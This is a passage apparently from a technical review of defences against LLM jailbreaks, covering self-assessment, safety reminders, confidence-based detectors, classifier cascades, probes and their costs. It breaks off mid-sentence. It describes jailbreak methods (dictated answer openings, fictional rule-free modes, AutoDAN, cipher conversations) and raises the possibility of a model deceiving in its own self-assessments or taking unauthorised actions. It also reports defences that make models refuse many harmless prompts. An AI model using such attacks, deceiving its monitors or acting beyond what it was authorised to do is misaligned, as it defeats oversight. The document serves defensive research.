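One objection to self-assessment is that the jailbreak has just persuaded the model that is doing the judging. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, accepts that small moderation models often can't reason well enough to understand a conversation, but points out that they are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment uses the same weights and context, so it works only if asking the model to reflect frees it from the attacker's framing.

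A model that has been tricked into giving a harmful answer may often still be able to judge that answer correctly. Judging a text is a different task from answering it, which is the general argument for self-checks, and SELF-GUARD provides some direct evidence. One of the nine jailbreaks it tested dictated the opening words of the answer, a trick Wei and colleagues had studied. This jailbreak succeeded 93% of the time on the undefended Vicuna 1.1 and 6% of the time with SELF-GUARD. SELF-GUARD's training encouraged the model to answer everything, so the tags probably account for most of the difference, and the model wrote them immediately after the answers it had been tricked into giving.

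Asking a model to assess a conversation from within it also risks the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, in which models rate their own work too favourably. Anthropic's design should reduce this bias, because Claude mainly assesses the user's request, which it didn't write, and its training rewards it for matching a different model's verdict. Neither feature helps when the attacker's story is convincing. If Claude believes that a request comes from a hospital's own security team, it will help and then report that it helped that team.

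Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as one layer added to Anthropic's other defences, and they have used its findings to improve other classifiers. A layer that fails when the target model fails can still be useful if it also catches things the other layers miss, and the large cases suggest that self-assessment does. O'Shei similarly expects businesses to keep both self-checks, for subtle misuse spread over many messages, and fixed controls that "the model cannot talk itself out of".

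But layers with different inputs don't protect against every shared error. 凤凰网 notes that Claude inherits its teacher's blind spots, and if Anthropic trains other classifiers on the same teacher's labels, those classifiers could inherit them too. The system has also flagged cases where Claude took actions that a user hadn't authorised. The objection is most serious in these cases, because a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments.

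## Changing the system prompt

A developer who can't retrain the target model can still change the instructions it receives before the user's words. Some researchers do this to make the model refuse more often. Others turn a model into a judge, which classifies the user's text instead of answering it. A few still let the model answer but try to widen a measurable difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so that an operator can set a threshold on it.

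### Reminding the model to be responsible

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed the user's prompt between two reminders. The first tells the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT", to avoid harmful or misleading content and to answer responsibly. The second repeats most of this after the prompt. The researchers had noticed that many jailbreaks put the model into a fictional "mode" with no rules. They expected these jailbreaks to have less effect if the surrounding instructions had already put the model into a responsible mode.

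Xie and colleagues tested the idea with 58 jailbreaks from a public website, each combined with ten harmful instructions, such as writing a blackmail letter. The reminders cut the attack success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), from 20% to 5% on GPT-4, and from 14% to 5% on Llama 2 13B. The rate on undefended ChatGPT was high partly because they had kept only jailbreaks that worked on it more than 20% of the time. On Vicuna 13B, the rate fell only from 87% to 70%. They suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the relevant values, and Vicuna's training had put little emphasis on them.

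Using both reminders worked better than using either alone, and the opening reminder worked better alone than the closing one. A version that praised the model for being responsible did slightly better than one that told it to be responsible.

In another test, the researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal people's email addresses. For addresses at the company that appeared most often in the data, the reminders reduced the success rate of a simple jailbreak from 63% to 21%, but that of a multi-step attack only from 93% to 80%. The multi-step attack included an invented reply in which the model had already accepted its new role, which may have weakened the reminder.

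Researchers still compare new defences with this one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses several versions of the reminder, chosen at random for each prompt, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses nearly the original wording.

### Putting safety before helpfulness

A reminder stresses safety but doesn't tell the model what to do when safety conflicts with being helpful. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that jailbreaks exploit this gap. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two worked examples, one answering a harmless question and one refusing a harmful one. The model must then write "internal thoughts" about whether following the user's request would break the rule before it writes its final response. The developer can hide these thoughts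 from the user.

They combined 50 jailbreaks with 20 harmful questions and compared this prompt with self-reminders. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
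| Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Larger Vicuna models were easier to jailbreak without a defence but harder with goal prioritisation. The researchers attribute both results to larger models being better at following instructions, whether the attacker's or the developer's. The comparison with self-reminders doesn't show how much the priority rule contributed, because the goal prioritisation prompt also added examples and a written analysis.

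The longer prompt made some ordinary answers worse. On one set of everyday questions, Vicuna 7B's win rate against a reference model fell from 72.5% to 50.0%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 96.3% to 87.5%.

Where training was possible, the researchers taught the model the priority rule directly. They paired each harmful question with two opposite instructions, one prioritizing safety and the other helpfulness, and trained the model to refuse under the first and comply under the second. Otherwise, it could have learned to refuse such questions regardless of the instruction. On Llama 2 13B, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with this training and 20.3% with ordinary training on refusals. However, the method also trains the model to write harmful answers, and relies on the developer's instruction to prevent them in use.

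Intention analysis, another defence from this period, has the model work out what the user wants before it responds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested it on six small open models with harmful requests in plain language. Five of the models failed to refuse a smaller share of the requests when they used it. Phi-3.5's share, for instance, fell from 31.5% to 7%, but Gemma 2's rose from 11% to 15%. Because the requests weren't jailbreaks, the results show only that the instruction usually makes models more cautious about openly harmful requests.

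### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

A safety prompt could work by helping the model recognise harmful requests, or by making it refuse more of the requests it already recognises as harmful. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on eight open models. They wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They examined the final layer's activations at the last token of the input, with and without each of three safety prompts.

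Even without a safety prompt, a simple boundary largely separated the models' activations for harmful questions from those for harmless ones. Adding safety prompts didn't noticeably improve the separation. They moved both groups of activations in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused.

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses anything above 0.5. Three harmful requests score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three harmless ones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. The model refuses two of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. If a safety prompt adds 0.2 to every score, the model refuses all three harmful requests, but also the harmless one that now scores 0.55. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would have the same effect. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the ranking of the requests, so the AUC stays the same.

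The real shifts were less uniform, and harmful questions often moved further towards refusal. The trade-off also depended on how cautious the model already was. The table shows this by comparing Meta's official safety prompt for Llama 2 with a shortened version.

| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, official | Harmful answered, short | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, official | Harmless refused, short |
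|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% | 10% |
| Orca 2 7B | 54% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 55% | 0% | 5% | 2% |

Llama 2 already refused all the harmful questions, so the official prompt only increased its false refusals. Orca 2 had little explicit safety training but improved greatly. A reminder may therefore work with less safety training than Xie and colleagues' result for Vicuna suggests, at least when the request is not disguised.

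Zheng and colleagues then trained a safety prompt to move the two groups in opposite directions. They started from an existing prompt and adjusted the numbers that represent its words inside the model. Let Δ be the change in a request's refusal score, relative to the original prompt. The main part of the penalty is −log σ(Δ) for a harmful request and −log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless one. If the score rises by 2, this part is about 0.13 for a harmful request and 2.13 for a harmless one.

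Training the safety prompt on only 200 questions reduced the average share of harmful AdvBench requests answered from 10.3% to 1.4%, and false refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. Jailbreaks with machine-generated strings attached succeeded 54.1% of the time without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the original prompt and 3.1% with the trained one.

Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the training objective that rewarded refusing harmful requests but kept a part that rewarded distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. This supports their conclusion that the models could already recognise the harm and mainly needed to act on it. The trained prompts corresponded to almost the same words as the originals, so a developer can't get the benefit by copying the text. They would need access to the model's internal representation of the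 prompt.

### Why a refusal is a poor flag

If an operator counts every refusal as a detected jailbreak, they have no score for ranking suspicious prompts or setting a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. They can adjust the detector only by rewording the instruction, and the effects are hard to predict, as with the shortened version of Meta's prompt on Mistral.

Refusals are also hard to recognise automatically. Zheng and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests in too many ways for a list of typical phrases to cover, and sometimes began with a refusal but then complied. They used Llama Guard to classify the answers instead. An operator who needs an auxiliary classifier to find refusals might as well use its output directly.

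An operator can get a score by asking the same question repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues generated 20 answers to each question and used the share of refusals to estimate the refusal probability. The operator can set a threshold on this estimate, but it varies only in steps of five percentage points and requires generating 20 answers to every prompt.

A system prompt that turns the model into a judge avoids these problems. It can contain the operator's policy and ask for a "yes" or "no" verdict, whose probability serves as a score, as it does when the question follows the text. However, an instance that only classifies can't also answer the user, so the operator needs a second run, which can't reuse the KV cache because the two system prompts differ. The hidden thoughts in goal prioritisation are a partial alternative. An operator could log them as verdicts without running a second instance,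 but they too need a score before anyone can adjust a threshold.

### Measuring confidence in the first token

Free Jailbreak Detection (Chen et al., September 2025) adds a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", to the prompt. It then measures the model's confidence in the first token of its reply, adjusted with a temperature, and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The method needs no additional run of the model because it uses the reply the model is already generating.

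Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. If *z*(*i*) is the logit of token *i* and *z*(max) is the highest, the confidence is

*P* = e^(*z*(max)/τ) / Σ e^(*z*(*i*)/τ)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary and τ is the temperature. Raising τ shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the probabilities more even. It never changes which token is most likely, but it can change which of two prompts has the more confident reply. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of logits.

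| Sample | Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

In sample A, one other token is nearly as likely as the top token. Sample B has two alternatives to its top token, each less likely than the one in A, and raising the temperature roughly doubles the probability of each. Suppose A comes from a harmless prompt and B from a jailbreak. At a temperature of 1, any threshold that flags B also flags A, but at a temperature of 2, a threshold of 0.6 flags only B.

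Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks tend to resemble B because they make several ways of beginning the response similarly likely. But when they used training data to choose the best temperature for each of six models, it was below 1 for two of them. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between probabilities instead of shrinking them, so this explanation can't hold for every model. An operator has to fit the temperature to the model.

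Changing the instruction made a larger difference than changing the temperature. The table gives the AUC for two attacks: AutoDAN, which searches automatically for readable jailbreaks, and Cipher, which has the model converse in cipher.

| Model | Attack | Confidence alone | With temperature | With instruction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
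| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | Cipher | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 7B | Cipher | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The AUC of 0.16 is worse than guessing because Vicuna was usually more confident when answering AutoDAN's jailbreaks. Flagging high confidence instead of low would have given an AUC of 0.84, slightly better than the full method. But it would also have reduced the AUC on Cipher from 0.64 to 0.36, and an operator doesn't know in advance which attack will arrive. The instruction's main benefit on Vicuna was to make low confidence a sign of both attacks.

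Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention. They estimated how much each part of the input contributed to Vicuna's first token and found that the instruction contributed more when the prompt was harmless. A jailbreak seems to draw attention away from the instruction, which then raises confidence less. This explanation is plausible, but the instruction doesn't always help: adding it reduced the AUC on Vicuna 13B from 0.90 to 0.72 against a different generator of readable jailbreaks.

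Even the better AUCs in the table leave too many false alarms for most services. At the thresholds reported for AutoDAN, the full method detected 93% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B but flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B, it detected 68% and flagged 23%. By comparison, Anthropic's deployed classifiers flag well under 1% of traffic. The method is also weak against an attacker who knows both the detector and the model.

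The researchers then trained the instruction's internal representation, much as Zheng and colleagues had done with safety prompts, which raised confidence on harmless prompts and lowered it on jailbreaks. On Vicuna 7B, the AUC rose from 0.80 to nearly 1.00 on AutoDAN, which was represented in the training data, and from 0.86 to 0.93 on Cipher, which wasn't. A trained instruction can therefore help detect a new attack, though the gain is smaller.

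### How much the wording matters

Chen and colleagues also tried four other instructions on Llama 2 7B, placing each before or after the user's prompt. The table gives the AUC.

| Instruction | AutoDAN, before | AutoDAN, after | Cipher, before | Cipher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Respond in a way that promotes safety." | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| "Provide an answer that prioritizes user safety." | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.956 | 0.897 |
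| "Remember you are a responsible and helpful LLM." | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.935 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.967 |

The first two instructions mean almost the same thing. Yet when the instruction came before the prompt, the chance of ranking an AutoDAN jailbreak as less suspicious than a harmless prompt was 3.8% with the first and 8.4% with the second. The last instruction doesn't mention safety but did about as well as the first. Developers therefore have to test several wordings, because they can't tell from the meaning which will work best.

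Some of these differences may come from the experiment rather than the wording. The paper reports two AUCs for Cipher with no instruction, 0.964 and 0.934. When placed before the prompt, three of the four instructions give an AUC below 0.964, but all four give one above 0.934. Gaps of two or three hundredths are therefore weak evidence for preferring one wording on Llama 2. The instruction's effect on Vicuna is far too large to explain this way.

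### The effect on ordinary answers

An instruction in the system prompt can change every answer, including those to harmless prompts. The instruction tested by Chen and colleagues raised the win rate on one test of ordinary answers from 9.4% to 19.6%, while the score on another went from 0.5 to 0.4. They conclude that it has little effect, but doubling the win rate, though an improvement, means the answers clearly changed. An operator who adds an instruction for detection should check how it affects ordinary answers.

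Xie and colleagues found that self-reminders barely changed ChatGPT's performance on most language tasks. The largest fall, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They suggest that the reminders made the model more likely to choose "neither". These tasks were unlikely to look dangerous, so they were a poor test for false refusals.

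*When LLM Defenses Backfire* covers more of the damage defences can do. It tested 11 defences on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics, and on XSTest, a set of plainly worded prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The table gives results for two of the six models. The answer check, from *LLM Self Defense*, asks a model whether a finished answer is harmful, while SELFDEFEND checks the prompt.

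| Defence | Mistral: harmful accepted | Mistral: harmless refused | Mistral: maths correct | Qwen2: harmful accepted | Qwen2: harmless refused | Qwen2: maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0.4% | 55% | 15% | 8.0% | 80% |
| Self-reminder | 28% | 0.8% | 54% | 19% | 2.4% | 75% |
| Goal prioritisation | 11% | 6.0% | 48% | 19% | 5.6% | 2% |
| Intention analysis | 14% | 5.2% | 1% | 9% | 14.0% | 30% |
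| Answer check | 26% | 4.8% | 55% | 14% | 21.6% | 80% |
| SELFDEFEND | 1% | 80.8% | 1% | 0.5% | 52.4% | 50% |

Self-reminders did little harm on these two models but also did not reduce the acceptance of harmful requests. On Llama 3.1, they reduced acceptance from 7.5% to 3%, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 81% to 48%. Results on one model are therefore a poor guide to results on another, even for a defence only a few sentences long.

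Goal prioritisation almost eliminated Qwen2's correct answers in mathematics. The model fully refused only 1.2% of ordinary conversations under the same defence, so false refusals can't explain the drop, and a developer who measured only refusals would have missed it. The format the defence requires probably interfered with solving the problems or with the automatic marking.

SELFDEFEND accepted almost no harmful requests, but on Mistral it also refused four-fifths of the harmless ones. In its original tests, the same method had reduced the share of ordinary prompts that GPT-4 answered by only about three percentage points. A small model told to look for harm may label nearly everything harmful, as Llama 2 did when Phute and colleagues asked it about harmless answers.

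The answer check did not change accuracy in mathematics because it runs after the model has finished and can only pass or block the result. It still blocked many harmless answers on Qwen2. An operator can find those blocks in a log and review them, but there is no such record when an instruction in the system prompt makes the model worse at arithmetic.

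## What the extra inference costs

A detector uses compute, may delay the answer, and costs the operator money for machines or for another company's service. Reducing one of these doesn't always reduce the others. A check that runs after the user has received the answer uses compute but causes no delay. A classifier can take twice as long on a CPU as on a GPU and still cost less than half as much, because CPUs are much cheaper to rent.

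### Counting the tokens

Suppose a user sends a 2,000-token prompt and the target model writes a 500-token answer. The operator then asks a judge a 30-token question about harm, and the judge replies with a 10-token verdict. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so multiplying tokens by model size gives a rough measure of compute. Without a check, the target model processes 2,500 tokens.

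| Check | Tokens processed | Size of the judge | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check in a fresh conversation | 2,540 | same as the target model | 102% |
| Same question added to the cached conversation | 40 | same as the target model | 1.6% |
| Separate classifier | 2,540 | one-tenth of the target model | 10% |

Running the self-check in a fresh context slightly more than doubles the compute because the judge processes the whole exchange again. If the conversation is cached, the model processes only the 40 new tokens.

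The cache can also reduce the computation needed for a long policy. NVIDIA explains that when two prompts begin with the same text, a model can skip the shared part in the second. An operator who puts the policy at the start of every check therefore has to process it only once, though the judge still has to process each new conversation. Sharing a cache between customers is risky because an unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else's prompt began the same way. Sharing only the policy avoids this, since every check contains it.

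Anthropic's self-assessment adds its instruction to the cached conversation. 凤凰网 reports that this increased inference compute by less than 2% on live traffic, with verdicts of about ten tokens. This is close to the 1.6% in the example, but both percentages depend on the length of the text. If a user asks a 50-token question and receives a 150-token answer, the same 40 tokens of instruction and verdict add 20%. If Anthropic's instruction is also about 30 tokens long, Claude must process an average of more than 2,000 new tokens per assessment to keep the increase below 2%.

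Ten tokens also seems too few for the verdict that Zhang and colleagues describe, which includes a sentence of explanation. A 40-token verdict would raise the overhead in the example from 1.6% to 2.8%, still far below the 23% that Cunningham and colleagues give for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

The difference between a fresh check and a cached one grows over a long conversation. Suppose the target model processes ten turns of 500 tokens each, or 5,000 in total. Checking the whole conversation so far in a fresh context after every answer means processing 500 tokens, then 1,000, and so on up to 5,000. With the questions and verdicts, this comes to 27,900 tokens, more than five times as many as the conversation itself. Adding the question to the cached conversation each time takes 400 extra tokens in all, or 8% of the conversation's total. A separate judge can avoid most of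 the repetition by keeping its own cache, but that takes memory for every open conversation.

### Reading is faster than writing

The number of tokens is a reasonable guide to compute but a poor guide to delay. A model can read many tokens at once because the whole text is already available, but it writes tokens one at a time. Writing also uses the hardware less efficiently, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token, while one fetch serves many tokens during reading.

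Suppose the target model reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 50. It takes 0.4 seconds to read the 2,000-token prompt and 10 seconds to write the answer. A self-check in a fresh conversation takes about 0.5 seconds to read the exchange and the question, and 0.2 seconds to write the verdict. This doubles the number of tokens but adds only 7% to the time. The cached check adds 2%, nearly all of it for writing the verdict. If the operator asked for a 200-token analysis before the verdict, either check would take about four seconds longer, so the length of the check's output would affect the time far more than caching would.

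Chen and colleagues used harmless prompts to measure the effect of extra runs on Llama 2. They compared three older methods with their own Free Jailbreak Detection, which uses the model's confidence in the first token of the reply it is already writing.

| Method | Extra runs of a model | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 394 seconds | – |
| Free Jailbreak Detection | 0 | 396 seconds | 0.5% |
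| Gradients | 1, forwards and backwards | 405 seconds | 3% |
| Improbable wording | 1 | 412 seconds | 5% |
| Ten altered copies | 10 | 1,568 seconds | 298% |

The gradient method computes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output, which requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. The ten-copy method randomly changes characters in ten copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and combines the responses.

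Of the older methods, which Chen and colleagues describe as expensive, only the ten-copy method adds much time. It took about four times as long as running no detector, rather than ten or eleven times, probably because the hardware processed several copies together. The other two add little time because they process the prompt once more without generating another answer. Free Jailbreak Detection takes 9 to 16 seconds less than those two, out of about 400, which is a small advantage for a method that flagged 13% of harmless prompts in one of its own tests.

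Token counts also don't reflect that each token takes more compute as the text gets longer. The 40 tokens of a cached check come at the end of the conversation, where the model has the most earlier tokens to compare each one with. The operator also has to keep the cache in memory until the check finishes, which leaves less room for other users' conversations.

### Cascades

A cascade runs an inexpensive detector on everything and a costlier one only on the cases that look suspicious. If the first stage costs *c*(1) per exchange, the second costs *c*(2), and the first stage escalates a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

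*C* = *c*(1) + *e* · *c*(2)

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used a first stage about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the larger classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute because it runs on every exchange. Escalating half as many exchanges would reduce the average only to 0.38, while halving the size of the first stage would reduce it to 0.27.

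An attack that the first stage passes as harmless never reaches the larger classifier. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks. A detector that flags one exchange in ten would be useless for blocking, but a false alarm at this stage only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. The cascade refused 0.036% of live traffic, almost the same rate as the single exchange classifier before it.

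The first stage can also do a simpler task than detecting harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI system whose first stage decides only whether the content is related to biology. Every harmless biology question then goes to the second stage, so the saving depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. If the first stage is a third the size of the second, the cascade stops saving compute once it sends two-thirds of the traffic to the second stage.

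The table compares the compute used by Anthropic's four systems, with the older pair of classifiers set to 100.

| System | Relative compute | Traffic read by the largest classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | all |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | all |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold fall from 150 to 27.8. The researchers had also moved to newer models and made the software more efficient, and they credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold reduction. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula gives. An operator who copied the design without the other improvements should expect to save about half rather than four-fifths.

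### A first stage that costs almost nothing

Because the first stage accounted for most of the remaining extra compute, Anthropic replaced it with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. A probe that reads every layer has about 188,000 weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier built from Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The target model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

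Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula reduces to *e* · *c*(2). The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic to the larger classifier, so the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Measured compute also fell by a factor of eight, from 27.8 to 3.5.

The compute saved depends on the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a probe and classifier together could be more robust than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Escalating 5.5% of live traffic to the classifier implies using about an eighteenth of the compute.

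All four figures for relative compute exclude the target model's own compute. If the older pair added about 23% to the target model's compute, as the first Constitutional Classifiers did, the system with the probe would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models, but it suggests that a probe backed by a classifier needs no more compute than self-assessment, in which the model has to process an instruction and generate a verdict after every answer.

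### Classifiers on ordinary processors

An operator who can't read the target model's activations needs another kind of first stage that takes little compute. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that run on CPUs with small neural networks that run on GPUs. The CPU classifiers use the frequency of words or short character strings in the prompt, along with simple measurements such as its length and share of capital letters, but they don't represent what the words mean.

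The table includes two of the CPU classifiers. The linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature, while LightGBM combines many small decision trees. The last two columns give detection rates for jailbreaks from sources in the training data and from sources held out of it.

| Classifier | Hardware | Time per prompt | Cost per million prompts | Detected, familiar sources | Detected, unfamiliar sources |
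|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, using words | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% |

Each cost is the processing time multiplied by the price of renting a machine. A million prompts at 49.4 milliseconds each occupy a machine for 13.7 hours, which costs $2.77 at $0.202 an hour. These estimates are rough, and all are probably too low, because the researchers timed the classifiers on more powerful machines than the ones they priced. They also processed one prompt at a time, but a GPU can process many together, which would lower its cost per prompt.

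On familiar sources, the classifier that used the least compute performed almost as well as the one that used the most. The CPU classifiers also held up better when the researchers disguised words with altered spellings and invisible characters. But on unfamiliar sources, the CPU classifiers missed about three-quarters of the attacks. Majhi and colleagues attribute these misses to vocabulary, because a classifier based on word frequencies gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data.

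At least one of the unfamiliar sources, AdvBench, consists of plainly worded harmful requests. The CPU classifiers may have learned to recognise the style of elaborate jailbreaks, which would leave them little basis for detecting requests without it. Mamba's 97.5% may be too high, because its training data seems to have included prompts from all the sources. Gemma, trained on the same restricted set as the CPU classifiers, detected 66.5%.

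A cascade that escalates only uncertain prompts will miss any attack that its first stage confidently rates as harmless. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade that escalates a prompt only if the CPU classifier's score is between 0.35 and 0.65. It blocks prompts with higher scores and allows those with lower ones. On the unfamiliar sources, 72% of attacks scored too low to be escalated, so the GPU model never checked them.

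The cascade sent 20% of these prompts to Mamba and cost $3.58 per million, about half as much as using Mamba on everything. But its F1 score was 0.57, compared with 0.98 for Mamba alone. Escalating prompts with a wider range of scores raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.57, but could not catch attacks that the CPU classifier confidently allowed.

The researchers also tried an even simpler first stage, a list of fixed text patterns placed before LightGBM. It cut the average time on familiar sources from 49 to 32 milliseconds but lowered F1 from 0.97 to 0.91, probably because no later stage could correct the patterns' wrong verdicts. An operator can look for such errors by sending the larger classifier a random sample of the prompts that an early stage has settled. A 1% sample adds only 0.01 · *c*(2) to the average cost.

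### Several model calls for every prompt

At the other extreme, *GuardrailAgent*, built by Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), calls a language model several times for each prompt. It has two agents, each using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with access to software tools. The input agent compares the prompt with known jailbreaks and, if it finds no close match, with summaries of attack techniques from research papers. The output agent compares the target model's answer with answers that earlier jailbreaks obtained.

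| Agent | Tokens read | Tokens written | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input agent | 8,500 | 1,600 | 6.8 seconds |
| Output agent | 5,300 | 360 | 3.6 seconds |

A prompt costs about $0.006 if the input agent blocks it and $0.009 if it goes through both agents. A million harmless prompts would therefore cost about $9,000, hundreds of times the cost of using the most expensive classifier that Majhi and colleagues priced. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the delay to waiting for the outside service that runs the model. Some of that wait must be the time the model takes to generate its response, so a faster connection would not remove all of it.

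With ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, as the target, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. An operator who needs a very low false-positive rate would therefore pay more for GuardrailAgent and get more false positives.

The output agent increases both cost and delay by about half but catches few additional attacks. Among jailbreaks that drew harmful answers from the target model, the input agent missed 13.7%. The output agent caught 15.9% of those, which raised the overall detection rate by about two percentage points.

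The output agent may be most useful for improving the input agent. When it catches a jailbreak that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection of examples. When Chang and colleagues started with an empty collection, the input agent's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. Most of that improvement came from attacks that reuse a template, since a stored example closely resembles the next attack of the same kind.

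### When the answer has to wait

GuardrailAgent sends a prompt to the target model only after the input agent has approved it, so every user with a harmless prompt waits an extra 6.8 seconds for the answer to begin. An operator could start the check and the answer together and hold back the text until the check finishes, as SELFDEFEND does. If the target model took 0.4 seconds to read the prompt and 10 seconds to write its answer, the complete answer would be ready after 10.4 seconds instead of 17.2, though the user would still see nothing for the first 6.8 seconds.

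Running the detector and the target model at the same time wastes the compute used for answers that the operator discards. The waste is small if the detector flags one prompt in 1,000. However, running them together can be dangerous if the target model can send emails or run programs, because discarding the text doesn't undo an action. The operator then has to hold back actions until the check finishes, even if the model can continue writing.

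A check that needs the whole answer can't start until the target model has finished writing. If the operator withholds the answer until the verdict, the user in the example sees a blank screen for 10 seconds before the check even begins. Otherwise, the verdict is useful only for later review, as with Anthropic's self-assessment. Self-assessment still has to run soon after the answer, while the conversation is in the KV cache, or it loses most of its compute advantage.

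Checking the answer in batches, as the exchange classifier from Cunningham and colleagues does, is a compromise between these options. It adds little compute only because the classifier keeps its own cache. Without one, checking a 500-token answer in batches of 50 would mean rereading the 2,000-token prompt and all the earlier batches each time, for a total of 22,750 tokens. With a cache, the classifier processes 2,500. A classifier a tenth the size of the target model would add 91% to the compute without a cache and 10% with one.

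The operator also has to choose whether to display each batch before or after the classifier reads it. At 50 tokens a second, holding back each 50-token batch keeps the display about a second behind the model. Showing the text immediately avoids this lag, but the user may read a batch of harmful text before the system stops the answer. Smaller batches reduce both problems but require more classifier calls.

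A probe doesn't need batches because the activations for each token are available as soon as the model has processed it. But if the probe escalates an exchange, the larger classifier has to read it from the beginning because it can't use the target model's cache. For 2,500 tokens at the reading speed in the example, this takes about half a second. The system can pause the answer during this time without most users noticing, because the probe escalates only about one exchange in 18.

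## How the kinds of detector compare and what they flag by mistake

Most published detection rates come from the detectors' own developers, who often test on data similar to the detectors' training data. Two independent comparisons, both involving the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, an AI safety centre in Paris, used the same tests for detectors from many developers. In July 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues ranked general-purpose models above every specialised product they tested. In June 2026, Waibl and colleagues found that specialised classifiers now matched general-purpose models on plainly worded requests, but that general-purpose models still did better on most jailbreaks.

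### The 2025 comparison

Mariaccia and colleagues assembled 990 plainly worded prompts. A third were harmful, a third harmless and a third borderline, such as one asking where to get a free copy of Photoshop. They turned these into more than 5,000 jailbreaks by altering characters in the text, inserting the prompts into story or role-play templates, or having another model rewrite them. They tested five specialised products and six general models, and told the general models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

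They ranked the detectors by the score

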